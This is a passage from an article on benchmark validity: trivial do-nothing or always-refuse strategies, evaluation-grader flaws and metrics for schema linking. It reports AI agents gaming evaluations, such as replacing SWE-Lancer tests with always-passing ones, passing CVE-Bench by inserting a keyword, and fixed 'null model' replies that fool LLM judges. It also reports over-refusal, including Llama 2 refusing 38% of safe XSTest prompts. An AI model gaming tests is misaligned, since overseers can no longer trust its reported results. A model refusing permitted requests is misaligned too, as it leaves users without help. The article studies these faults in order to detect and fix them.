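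WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a smaller version of the problem. Some of its tasks have no answer, so the correct response is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that grades these tasks marks an empty reply as correct, so an agent that does nothing scores about 4.4%.

### Why not delete these tasks?

Tasks where nothing should change test whether an agent will refuse an improper request, and real agents often fail them. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each conversation got one of four labels:

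| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task needs a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task needs no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

Without added safeguards, premature commitments occurred in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. An airline deploying these agents would want to know this, but a benchmark without no-change tasks couldn't detect it. Such a benchmark would also favour agents that do whatever the customer asks.

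The four labels separate failures that a single score combines, but an agent that does nothing would still get "correct refusal" on every no-change task, even though it never replied to the customer. To distinguish it from an agent that did refuse, a grader has to check what the agent said or whether it looked up the relevant record.

### Have later versions fixed it?

τ²-bench probably still lets an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing. Im describes its official grader as comparing the final database with the expected one, as the original τ-bench did. If a task requires no change to the database, an agent that does nothing passes, unless the task also requires something else.

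Inspect Evals' *Tau2* describes a separate implementation whose airline tasks also have goals written in ordinary language, and a grading model decides whether the agent met them. A silent agent would fail a goal such as "the agent explains that the ticket is non-refundable" but meet one such as "the agent does not cancel the flight". GPT-5 scored 58.0% on this version and 62.5% on the official leaderboard, but the gap is smaller than the standard error of 7.1 points, so the scores don't show whether the extra goals make a difference.

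The tasks have changed too. Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Regrading 800 older conversations under the new criteria reversed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and changed the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points. The 38% figure therefore may not apply to the current release.

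A trivial strategy's score matters most when other scores are close to it. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that a small model scored 42.5% on τ²-bench airline with a fixed schedule and 46.5% with the paper's speed-up method, at similar cost. If a do-nothing agent still scored 38%, those results would be only 4.5 and 8.5 points above it.

Removing faulty tasks can also unintentionally change the score that a do-nothing agent gets. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from a leaderboard run at Princeton, keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Its stated reasons for removing tasks include wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and flight dates in the past, but not that an agent can pass by doing nothing. A do-nothing agent passes 19 of the original tasks, so it would score 73% on the clean version if all 19 were kept and zero if none were.

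### Scores below the floor

Some capable models have scored worse on τ-bench than an agent that does nothing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 30% on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 16% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%, all using the same general-purpose program, the HAL Generalist Agent.

An agent can fall below the floor by making changes it shouldn't, but Liu found that it can also do so when its conversations aren't graded. τ-bench calculates a score only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a tool that closes it or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a last message and quit, and no stop signal followed, so the grader never ran and the leaderboard recorded a zero. Only 51% of the Generalist's conversations were graded, compared with 98% for a program written specially for the benchmark.

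Liu then graded the missing conversations. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with the specialised program. But most of the gain came from tasks where the reference solution only reads data, which an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The 23 extra passes on these tasks are much better evidence of skill, because the agent made the required change in all of them.

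An agent that changes nothing may get full marks or zero on the same task, depending on how the conversation ended. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problem and now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, but they haven't recalculated them.

Reading the logs may not reveal what an agent did, either. τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used, and the leaderboard saved the replayed steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found replayed steps in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the log contained the complete reference solution.

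A similar rule about how conversations end can make one fixed action look best at every point. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an attempt to train a controller that decides what an agent should do next, such as continuing or handing the customer to a human. To find the best action at each point, the researchers copied a τ²-bench conversation, forced one action and let the copy run for a fixed number of turns. The benchmark's grader gives a score only if the agent or the customer ends the conversation. Handing over was the only action that ended it automatically, so every other action scored zero.

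The controller then made the same choice as the best fixed rule on all 6,771 test decisions. The training data contained nothing beyond that rule for it to learn. The paper reports the result as uninterpretable.

A do-nothing agent should get no credit for work it hasn't done, but penalising inaction on every task would also penalise agents that are right to stop. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that common graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to proceed and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Under such a grader, an agent that is missing information does at least as well by guessing as by stopping to ask.

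### Errors that silence avoids

Tests of factual accuracy have a similar fault when they count only false statements. TruthfulQA, introduced by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2021, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" is truthful. A model that always gave this answer would score 100%, while the human answers in the original study scored 94% and the best model at the time scored 58%.

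The benchmark's designers knew this, so they also scored whether each answer was informative. "I have no comment" is uninformative, so a model that always gives this answer scores zero on the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. A reader who sees only the truthfulness score can't tell whether a model is knowledgeable or evasive.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, has a more recent example. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly:

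hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It leaves out correct answers so that a model can't lower its rate just by knowing more. But a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, the best possible. Take three invented models that each face 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
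|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Declines when unsure | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% | 27% | 30 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The third model's strategy is obvious from its accuracy. The last column gives the index Artificial Analysis uses to combine the two kinds of result. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, ignores declined questions, and scales the total to run from −100 to 100. The second model scores highest because it gave 35 fewer wrong answers than the first, although it also gave five fewer correct ones.

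Always declining still earns an index of zero, which beats any model that is wrong more often than it is right. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in 2025, only three of the models it evaluated scored above zero, so a model that declined everything would have ranked fourth. Whether this is a fault depends on how the model is used. If a wrong answer would harm someone as much as a right one would help, they are better off with no answers than with a model that is usually wrong, but people who can easily check the answers are better off with the model.

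The hallucination rate is a useful description of a model's behaviour as long as it is reported with accuracy. Used alone to choose or train a model, it has the same flaw as recall in reverse, because a model can always lower its rate by declining questions it would have got wrong.

### Refusing every request

Safety tests often send a model dangerous requests and count how many it helps with. A model that refuses everything, even a request for a soup recipe, gets a perfect score. As with truthfulness, the test counts only one kind of error, which here is helping when the model should refuse. It doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

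Researchers responded with tests of over-refusal. *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. On a test with only dangerous prompts, this caution would have raised the model's score.

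Over-refusal tests need harmful prompts as well as safe ones, because a model that agrees to everything gets a perfect score on the safe ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts that models might wrongly refuse, and adds 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer indiscriminately.

Results for safe and unsafe prompts should also be reported separately. If an evaluator pooled all 450 XSTest prompts into one score, always refusing would earn 44% and always complying would earn 56%. A model that scored 56% might be distinguishing some safe prompts from unsafe ones, or it might be complying with every prompt.

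Even separate results for safe and dangerous prompts can mislead if the grader checks only the wording of replies. Some automatic graders look for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" and treat any reply without one as compliance. A model that answered every prompt with "That's an interesting question" would pass all the safe prompts and fail all the dangerous ones, although its replies neither helped nor harmed anyone.

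### Grading the report instead of the work

Some graders give credit for how an output looks, so an agent can score well without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues found a striking case in ComtradeBench, which they describe as a retrospective audit of their own work. The benchmark asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result with a log and a short description. They gave the grader three prepared submissions, each with the same tidy log:

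| Submission | Score from the grader | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| The correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |

The grader never compared the records with the true ones. Its "correctness" component checked only that the number of records matched the number the agent had declared. Its "robustness" component gave credit for writing in the log that the agent had retried a failed request, whether or not the agent had obtained the data. In a related test, correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398 points, while invented data with a well-formed description lost none.

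The benchmark had a second fault that hid the first. The program around the model handled retries, duplicates and submission, so the model had little to do. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. After the researchers gave those jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

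Zhang and colleagues also examined the graders of eight other benchmarks and found that none relied purely on form. Most compare an answer, a file or a database with a known correct result. Of the exceptions, ToolBench worried them most. It uses a language model to decide whether an agent succeeded, with no correct answer to check against.

### One reply that wins every comparison

Language models often grade other models' answers to open-ended questions, because human judges are slow and expensive. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, could win. They tried it on three popular benchmarks, all with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 as the judge:

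| Benchmark | Questions | Score of the null model | Best verified score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

The first two benchmarks compare each answer with one from a reference model and report how often the tested model wins. MT-Bench gives each answer a score. Human judges would have given the null model no credit, because its reply didn't address any of the questions.

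Fixed replies that praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful reply made the judge model misidentify which parts of its prompt were the answers to compare. A handwritten version won 76.8% of the time, and an automatic search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%. The search used questions from a different, public collection, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret wouldn't have prevented this attack.

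AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its scores to offset model judges' tendency to prefer long answers. The null model's reply was short, so the adjustment inflated its score further, from 76.9% to 86.5%.

An agent can pass τ-bench tasks by doing nothing, without anyone intending to cheat, but an ordinary model is very unlikely to produce the null model's reply by accident. The other scores on these leaderboards therefore weren't necessarily false, though a high score alone can't prove that a model answered the questions. Training a model to score well with such a judge could also teach it to cheat, since the automatic search found a better cheat by trying changes and keeping those that worked.

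Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, released in 2025, has new questions and uses newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The text that fooled the 2023 judge may well fail with these models, but changing the judge only deals with attacks that people have already found.

Model judges can also be misled when nobody is trying to cheat. Im compared several judges with human annotators, who had found 11 conversations where a customer-service agent made a change that the policy forbade. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

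The main judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11 conversations, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy or the full transcript didn't help. It repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task needed a change with whether the agent made one. But using the rule requires knowing the right outcome in advance, and a company judging real conversations usually doesn't know it.

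A stronger judge still passed 6 of the 11. When Im gave that judge the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. If an evaluator counted only the forbidden changes caught, this judge would get a perfect score, and so would a judge that failed every conversation without reading it.

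## How can an evaluator detect a trivial strategy?

An evaluator can detect a trivial strategy by entering it in the test as if it were a real system. If the strategy scores well, a high score on that test doesn't prove skill. The full procedure has six steps, most of which require little more than a few extra runs of the grading code.

### The six steps

Step 1: Score several trivial strategies with the real grading code. These five cover most of the faults described so far:

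| Strategy | In schema linking | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Return everything | Every column | Extra items cost nothing |
| Return nothing | No columns | The right result is sometimes no action, or the grader accepts a blank |
| Return a random set | As many random columns as the real selector returned | The score comes from the size of the output |
| Give one constant answer | The same columns for every question | The questions are too alike, or the grader rewards form |
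| Use a model that can't see the question | Columns that a model picks from the schema alone | The rest of the prompt gives the answer away |

An evaluator has to run the strategies through the real scoring code, because many faults are in the code and not in the formula. The evaluator also has to draw random sets many times, since a single draw may score well by luck.

KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics chips, shows why an evaluator should test a constant answer. Its grader runs each program on random numbers and compares the output with the correct one. Zhu and colleagues found that for some tasks, the correct output barely depends on those numbers. One such task is to compute relu(x − 2), which is zero whenever x is below 2. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a program that always returns zeros passes.

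An evaluator can adapt the blind model to other tests by withholding whatever the task is supposed to require. For example, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) limits the number of turns an agent may take, and measures a task's depth as the smallest limit under which some model passes. If a model can pass a supposedly long task in one turn, the task doesn't test whether a model can sustain work over many turns.

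The second step is to score a reference solution, because a broken grader that fails everything would give every trivial strategy zero, which looks like a perfect result in step 1. In schema linking, the reference solution is the gold set, which should get 100% recall and 100% precision. A lower score means that the grading code or the data is wrong.

Evaluators need to rerun reference solutions from time to time. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. An automatic reference solution could have revealed the broken tasks, but OSWorld has none. Zhang and colleagues found and excluded an impossible task in their own ComtradeBench. It required an agent to write out 750 records, more than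 fit in one submission, so even perfect work would have had an F1 below 0.5.

The third step is to print these rows beside the results for real systems. A recall of 64% is well above chance if random picking gets 15%, but only slightly above it if random picking gets 60%. A real system that scores below a trivial strategy, or barely above it, is a warning sign.

The fourth step is to report the size of the output. For a selector, this is the average number of columns returned, and for an agent, it might be the number of changes it made or questions it answered. If the systems with the highest recall also return the most, the ranking may reflect size alone.

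The fifth step is to split the results by whether the selector changed anything. If its advantage shrinks without the pass-through questions, as it did when Beskorovainyi set aside 652 of them, the overall average was misleading.

In step 6, the evaluator lists the items that a trivial strategy passes, then repairs or removes them. If the list is short, those items are probably faulty. If returning everything passes the whole test, the measure is at fault and editing the items won't help. Repairing an item is often better than removing it. For example, an airline task in which the agent should refuse a refund can be repaired just by requiring the agent to explain the refusal as well. After a repair, the evaluator should repeat steps 1 and 2, because a stricter grader may reject correct work.

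### The procedure on the library database

Suppose the library's test has five questions and is used to compare two selectors. The fallback selector from the first section returns the whole schema when its confidence is low. The pruning selector always leaves out part of the schema.

| Question | Gold columns | Fallback selector | Pruning selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which members have a book out at the moment? | 4 | 6 columns, 3 gold | 8 columns, 4 gold |
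| In which languages does the library have books? | 1 | 1 column, 1 gold | 5 columns, 1 gold |
| How many members have ever borrowed a book? | 2 | All 40 | 5 columns, 1 gold |
| Which authors come from Norway? | 2 | All 40 | 6 columns, 2 gold |
| How many branches are there? | 0 | 3 columns | 6 columns |

The reference query for the last question names no columns, so its gold set is empty and recall is 0/0. Suppose the grading code counts this as 100%.

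The constant answer in this example is the whole of the members and loans tables. The blind model picks eight columns that look generally useful: the names and IDs of members, the titles and IDs of books, and the columns that link them through loans and copies. Steps 1 to 4 give these results:

| Strategy | Average columns returned | Recall | Strict recall | Recall after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
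| Everything | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | 0 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Random, same sizes as the fallback selector | 18 | 64% | 61% | 45% |
| Random, same sizes as the pruning selector | 6 | 32% | 23% | 15% |
| Always members and loans | 10 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Model that can't see the question | 8 | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| Gold set | 1.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fallback selector | 18 | 95% | 80% | 95% |
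| Pruning selector | 6 | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Returning nothing should score zero, but it scores 20%. By listing the items that this strategy passes (step 6), the evaluator can find the faulty one, which is the question about branches. The evaluator can repair that question with Glass and colleagues' convention, which counts branches.branch_id as gold. The table's last column shows recall after this repair, assuming that both selectors had returned branch_id.

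The constant answer still gets 40%, because two of the five questions are about members and loans. A larger test with more varied questions would lower that figure.

The fallback selector has higher recall than the pruning selector, but it returns three times as many columns. After the repair, its recall is 50 points above that of a random selection of the same size, while the pruning selector's is 75 points above. Step 5 explains the difference. On three of the five questions, the fallback selector's recall was 92%, compared with 100% for the pruning selector. Its overall lead came entirely from the other two, on which it returned every column.

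Returning everything still gets 100% after the repair, and only a different measure can change that.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues included several of these checks in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for people who build or use tests of AI agents. They based it on their own experience, earlier reports of faults, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. The checklist has three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to test. The second is outcome validity, which means that a passing grade reflects real success. The third covers what the benchmark's developers report.

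These items deal most directly with trivial strategies and reference solutions:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R.13 | Report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing |
| O.b.2 | An agent can't pass by listing every possible answer |
| O.b.3 and O.h.2 | An agent is unlikely to pass by guessing |
| O.g.3 | An agent can't pass by making a trivial change to its environment |
| T.9 | Provide a program that solves the tasks automatically |

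The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Nine included no results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test for general assistants, which got credit for reporting a search engine's results, although a search engine uses the question and so is not strictly a trivial agent.

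Six of the ten benchmarks had a reference solution. One of the six was τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, so having a reference solution does not remove the need to test trivial agents.

The checklist also helped to correct CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack websites. One attack makes the database pause with a SLEEP command. The grader only checked whether the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another attack, the researchers noticed that agents passed in every trial run, and found that the agents could reach the target server directly without attacking the website.

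A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies, so its total is a poor measure of how serious its faults are. SWE-Lancer, a freelance programming benchmark, satisfied eight of the ten task-validity items. But agents could open the archive that held its tests, replace them with one that always passes, and score 100% without solving anything.

The paper also includes a model report for BIRD, in which an agent that does nothing scores 0% on execution accuracy. On the same benchmark, returning the full schema gets 100% recall, so an evaluator has to check what trivial strategies score on each measure separately.

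### MultiVerse, a benchmark that publishes its floor

Few benchmark papers report a trivial agent's score, but *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026) does. The benchmark simulates 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack, and gives agents errands that involve several of them. An agent that sends one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools passed 0 of 397 tasks. The rest of the paper lists 396 tasks, so the researchers may have dropped one after this check. The best system, GPT-6 Astra running in a program called OpenHands, passed 70.0%.

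An agent that does nothing fails partly because 389 of the 396 reference solutions change a record. The benchmark also checks the agent's final message on 161 tasks, including requests that need an answer but no change. An agent must pass every check that applies to a task.

Yang and colleagues also replayed every reference solution to check that it passed, but this doesn't guarantee that the grader accepts other correct solutions. They estimate that their checking code at first wrongly rejected 2.1% of all attempts. For example, one message postponed a software release, but the code rejected it for containing the words "deploy tonight". They found such errors by comparing the code's results with a language model's, and then corrected the code.

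The MultiVerse paper scores its own benchmark and five similar ones on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. MultiVerse satisfied 28 of the 33 applicable items, the most of the six, and was the only one to report a trivial agent's results. This is a self-assessment, but anyone can check the papers to see which ones report a trivial agent's results.

### Tools that automate the checks

Some tools for building benchmarks already run reference solutions automatically. Harbor, from the creators of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, requires each task to include a solution script. Its built-in Oracle agent copies the script into the test environment and runs it. Agent Skills' *Harbor*, a guide to building such tasks, requires this run to pass 100%. In Harbor, an agent is any program that uses a standard interface, so an evaluator can also write one that exits immediately.

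Another approach tests both conditions at once. *Fail-to-pass* tests should fail in the untouched environment and pass after the reference solution has run. If doing nothing were enough, they would pass from the start. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes a system that builds tasks automatically and runs the reference solution against such tests. The system also runs *pass-to-pass* tests, which should pass both before and after, to check that the solution broke nothing. Only 15,389 of 36,846 candidate tasks (41.8%) passed validation, so these checks can reject a large share of automatically generated tasks.

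BenchAudit, a tool from Zhang and colleagues, tries a wider range of prepared answers: correct work, an empty submission, invented data, data with duplicates, and correct data with a contradictory description. Zhang and colleagues also submitted five prepared answers to each of 400 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly. The correct call passed on every item, and none of the four faulty calls did. BenchAudit marks each check as "pass", "fail" or "not probed", so readers can tell a check that wasn't run from one the benchmark passed.

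BenchGuard, the tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), mostly checks tasks without running them. A language model compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and reports contradictions. This may reveal a fault that no prepared answer triggers, but the model can miss faults or report ones that don't exist.

### Faults that both checks miss

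A benchmark can fail an agent that does nothing, pass a reference solution and still misreport what happened. In September, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) looked for such cases in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. They examined 34 tools from four benchmarks, each described as changing something, such as a booking or a medical record. They listed what each tool should do according to its description. For three of the benchmarks, a program then called the tools in a fresh environment and compared the records before and after.

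The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the tool returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. The grader checks for that message and checks the contents of the request. Of the 150 tasks that require a change, it grades 60 entirely from the conversation. For the other 90, it also reads the records but doesn't check whether the change was made.

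Neither check would reveal the problem, because an agent that did nothing would never receive the success message and a correct request would pass. The benchmark's paper states that it doesn't carry out these requests, but the agent isn't told. Its scores for these tasks, up to 71.33%, are a useful measure of whether a model can write the correct request, but they don't show that any agent updated a record.

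Bellibatlu and colleagues found a different fault in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. One tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but the code that enforces this was disabled. The researchers edited the 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool so that each one suspends the line before adding data and reactivates it afterwards. The grader gave every edited solution full marks, but all of them failed once the researchers repaired the tool. None of the original solutions uses the tool on an inactive line, so replaying them couldn't have exposed the fault. The experiment doesn't show how often real agents would add data to an inactive line.

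The audit confirmed seven faults in tools and one in a grader. The researchers found seven of the eight by reading code and the other with an automatic code scan. Running the tools confirmed some of these faults but uncovered none. In a later check of 12 more tools, running them revealed a new fault, in a calendar tool that left cancelled events in its listings. When the researchers planted faults, their program missed most of them, usually because no test call triggered the fault.

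### What does a low floor prove?

A low floor shows only that the strategies the evaluator tried don't work. On AlpacaEval 2.0, simple fixed replies almost never won, so an evaluator who had tried only those would have concluded that constant answers were harmless, even though a more complex fixed reply fooled the judge. Likewise, an agent that did nothing on SWE-Lancer would presumably fail the tests, so its score wouldn't reveal that other agents could replace the tests.

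MultiVerse has a smaller gap of this kind. Some of its tasks leave out a detail that only the user knows, to test whether agents ask for it. In 248 of 18,000 attempts at one group of these tasks, the agent passed without any reply from the user. In 169 of the 248, it happened to pick the expected option from several visible ones. On a task with ten playlists, the agent chose the same title in all 45 of these successful attempts. An agent that always guessed the obvious option would have revealed this gap, but the do-nothing agent couldn't. The evaluator could fix such tasks by making a less obvious option correct.

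A test might not measure what it is meant to, even if no trivial strategy works on it. The model report for BIRD says that the do-nothing agent's 0% confirms "the rigor of our evaluation implementation", but also that 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 were wrong. An agent that answers those questions correctly might fail them, while the do-nothing agent would still score 0%, as it should.

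## Which measures correct the fault, and what do they get wrong?

A measure that corrects the fault in recall should give a low score to both the full schema and an empty selection. Several measures do this, but each also weighs extra columns against missing ones, and with the wrong weights, a worse selector can score higher than a better one.

This table shows scores for five selections for the library question about open loans, which needs 4 of the 40 columns. The six-column selection contains three of the four needed columns and three unneeded ones.

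| Columns returned | F1 | F6 | F1+ | Rescaled recall | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The original 6 | 60% | 74% | 0% | 71% | 67% |
| Those 6 and loans.returned_on | 73% | 98% | 73% | 100% | 92% |
| All but one unneeded column | 19% | 81% | 19% | 100% | 3% |
| All 40 | 18% | 80% | 18% | undefined | 0% |

Definitions of the last three measures follow below.

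### F-scores

With *h* hits, *g* gold items and *r* returned items, an F-score is:

F = (1 + β²) × h / (β² × g + r)

An empty selection has no hits, so it scores zero. The full schema has every hit. If π is the share of the schema that is relevant, then:

F of the full schema = (1 + β²) × π / (β² × π + 1)

On BIRD, a query needs an average of 1.94 of 7.44 tables, so π is about 26%. Returning the full schema therefore gives a table F1 of about 41% but an F6 of about 93%. Extra tables hardly affect F6 because each one adds 1 to the denominator, while each gold table adds 36. A selection with full recall keeps an F6 above 50% until it is 38 times as large as the gold set.

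Counting columns lowers the full schema's scores to an F1 of about 12% and an F6 of about 71%. On a database with 812 columns, five of them gold, its F6 would be 19%. F6 can therefore be used to detect a selector that returns everything from a large schema, but not from a small one.

*SchemaGraphSQL* (Safdarian, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports F6 for tables on the BIRD development set. Its best selector scored 95.43%, compared with 93.92% for the selector by Glass and colleagues, which the paper describes as the previous leader. Returning the full schema scores 93%, close to both.

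The 93% is approximate because it divides one average by another, which gives large databases more weight. The F-scores that Safdarian and colleagues report match those calculated from averaged precision, so the full schema's comparable F6 is probably above 93%. The full schema would exceed the 93.92% if its average precision were about 29.5%, and the 95.43% if it were about 36%.

Safdarian and colleagues have a language model name the tables that a query filters on and the tables that hold its output. A program then adds the tables on the shortest foreign-key paths between them. These are results for three versions of the selector, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the SQL:

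| Selection | Precision | Recall | F1 | F6 | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | about 26% | 100% | about 41% | about 93% | 51.50% |
| One filter table, one output table | 94.89% | 84.02% | 89.12% | 84.28% | 59.97% |
| Several of each, model picks the path | 90.87% | 95.10% | 92.93% | 94.98% | 61.47% |
| Several of each, all shortest paths | 86.21% | 95.71% | 90.71% | 95.43% | 62.91% |

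F6 ranks the three versions in the same order as execution accuracy, while F1 ranks the middle one highest. Safdarian and colleagues conclude that the selector with the highest F6 always leads to the highest accuracy. But they don't calculate F6 for the full schema, which scores about 9 points higher than the first version on F6 and 8.47 points lower on accuracy. Selection may not explain the whole accuracy gap, because the prompt for selected schemas also suggested how to join the tables. With Gemma-3-4B, the weakest of the four models they tested, the full schema did slightly better than the first version.

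F6 comes from Glass and colleagues, who wanted to choose a threshold for their selector. They tried thresholds from a 50% probability of relevance down to about 0.25%, and compared each F-score's ranking of the thresholds with their ranking by execution accuracy. The rank correlation, averaged over four versions of Spider, was −0.62 for F1, 0.62 for F3, 0.91 for F6 and 0.82 for F7. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

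That is good evidence for using F6 to tune this selector on Spider, but weaker evidence for using it to compare different selectors. On Spider's development set, another selector that Glass and colleagues trained had an F6 of 97.15% and led to 77.3% accuracy. Using the full schema led to 78.7% accuracy, although its F6 would be only about 82%.

### A zero for any missing item

Recall+ and Precision+, the measures from *Knapsack Optimization-based Schema Linking for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation*, are zero on any question where the selection lacks a gold item. F1+ is their harmonic mean, averaged over questions. The full schema still gets a Recall+ of 100%, but its F1+ equals its F1, about 12% for BIRD columns.

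The paper reports these column results on the BIRD development set, where KaSLA is its own selector and "SL" marks the selection step of a larger system:

| Selector | Recall+ | Precision+ | F1+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaSLA | 81.29% | 53.53% | 62.78% |
| TA-SL | 54.69% | 52.31% | 53.20% |
| RSL-SL | 57.11% | 35.14% | 40.60% |
| CodeS-SL | 85.14% | 18.65% | 29.56% |
| CHESS-SL | 14.93% | 7.09% | 9.03% |

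Recall+ ranks CodeS-SL first, but F1+ ranks KaSLA far ahead of it. In the paper's experiment, replacing CodeS-SL with KaSLA inside the CodeS system raised execution accuracy from 57.63% to 60.17%, which is consistent with the F1+ ranking but not the Recall+ ranking.

F1+ exaggerates such differences, though. Replacing CHESS-SL with KaSLA raised F1+ by 54 points but the CHESS system's accuracy by only about 2 points, from 61.34% to 63.30%.

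Giving a zero to any selection that misses a column also makes the full schema look better relative to selectors that sometimes miss one. If the rough estimate of 12% is right, the full schema would beat CHESS-SL. In the library example, the six-column selection misses one column, so its F1+ is zero, below the full schema's 18%.

An all-or-nothing score is also very sensitive to the gold set, since one wrongly listed column can turn a question's score from 100% to zero. CHESS answered 61.34% of the questions correctly but selected the complete gold set for only 14.93%, so most of its correct answers came from questions that F1+ scores as zero. Cao and colleagues list 89.70% strict recall for the same system, which can't describe the same selections scored in the same way as the 14.93% figure.

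### A higher F1 can go with worse SQL

F1 gives the full schema a low score, but it can mislead in the opposite direction by rewarding a selector that leaves out too much. *CHS-SQL* tested several selectors on Spider's 1,034 development questions, with CodeLlama-7B writing the SQL. The F6 column below is calculated from the paper's precision and recall:

| Selection | Column precision | Column recall | F1 | F6 | Execution accuracy |
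|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, columns only | 87.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 69.6% |
| CHS-SQL, tables and columns filtered | 45.9% | 97.5% | 62.4% | 94.6% | 69.5% |
| DTS-SQL | 26.3% | 97.0% | 41.5% | 90.4% | 73.1% |
| CHS-SQL | 19.2% | 99.2% | 32.2% | 89.2% | 73.6% |
| CHS-SQL with value matching | 15.5% | 100% | 26.9% | 87.2% | 72.2% |
| RESDSQL | 15.5% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
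| Full schema | 11.2% | 100% | 20.1% | 82.4% | 66.0% |

The selector with the highest F1 led to about 41 fewer correct answers than standard CHS-SQL, whose F1 was just over a third as high. Standard CHS-SQL and DTS-SQL choose tables and keep every column in them, which lowers precision but protects against missing a needed column.

Both F-scores correctly rank the full schema last, but neither ranks the best selector first. F6 scores the version of CHS-SQL that filters columns as well as tables above the standard version, although it led to 4.1 points lower accuracy. The paper suggests that this version may balance precision and recall poorly, and that the columns it missed may be spread over many questions, so fewer questions had everything they needed. Strict recall would have tested the second explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

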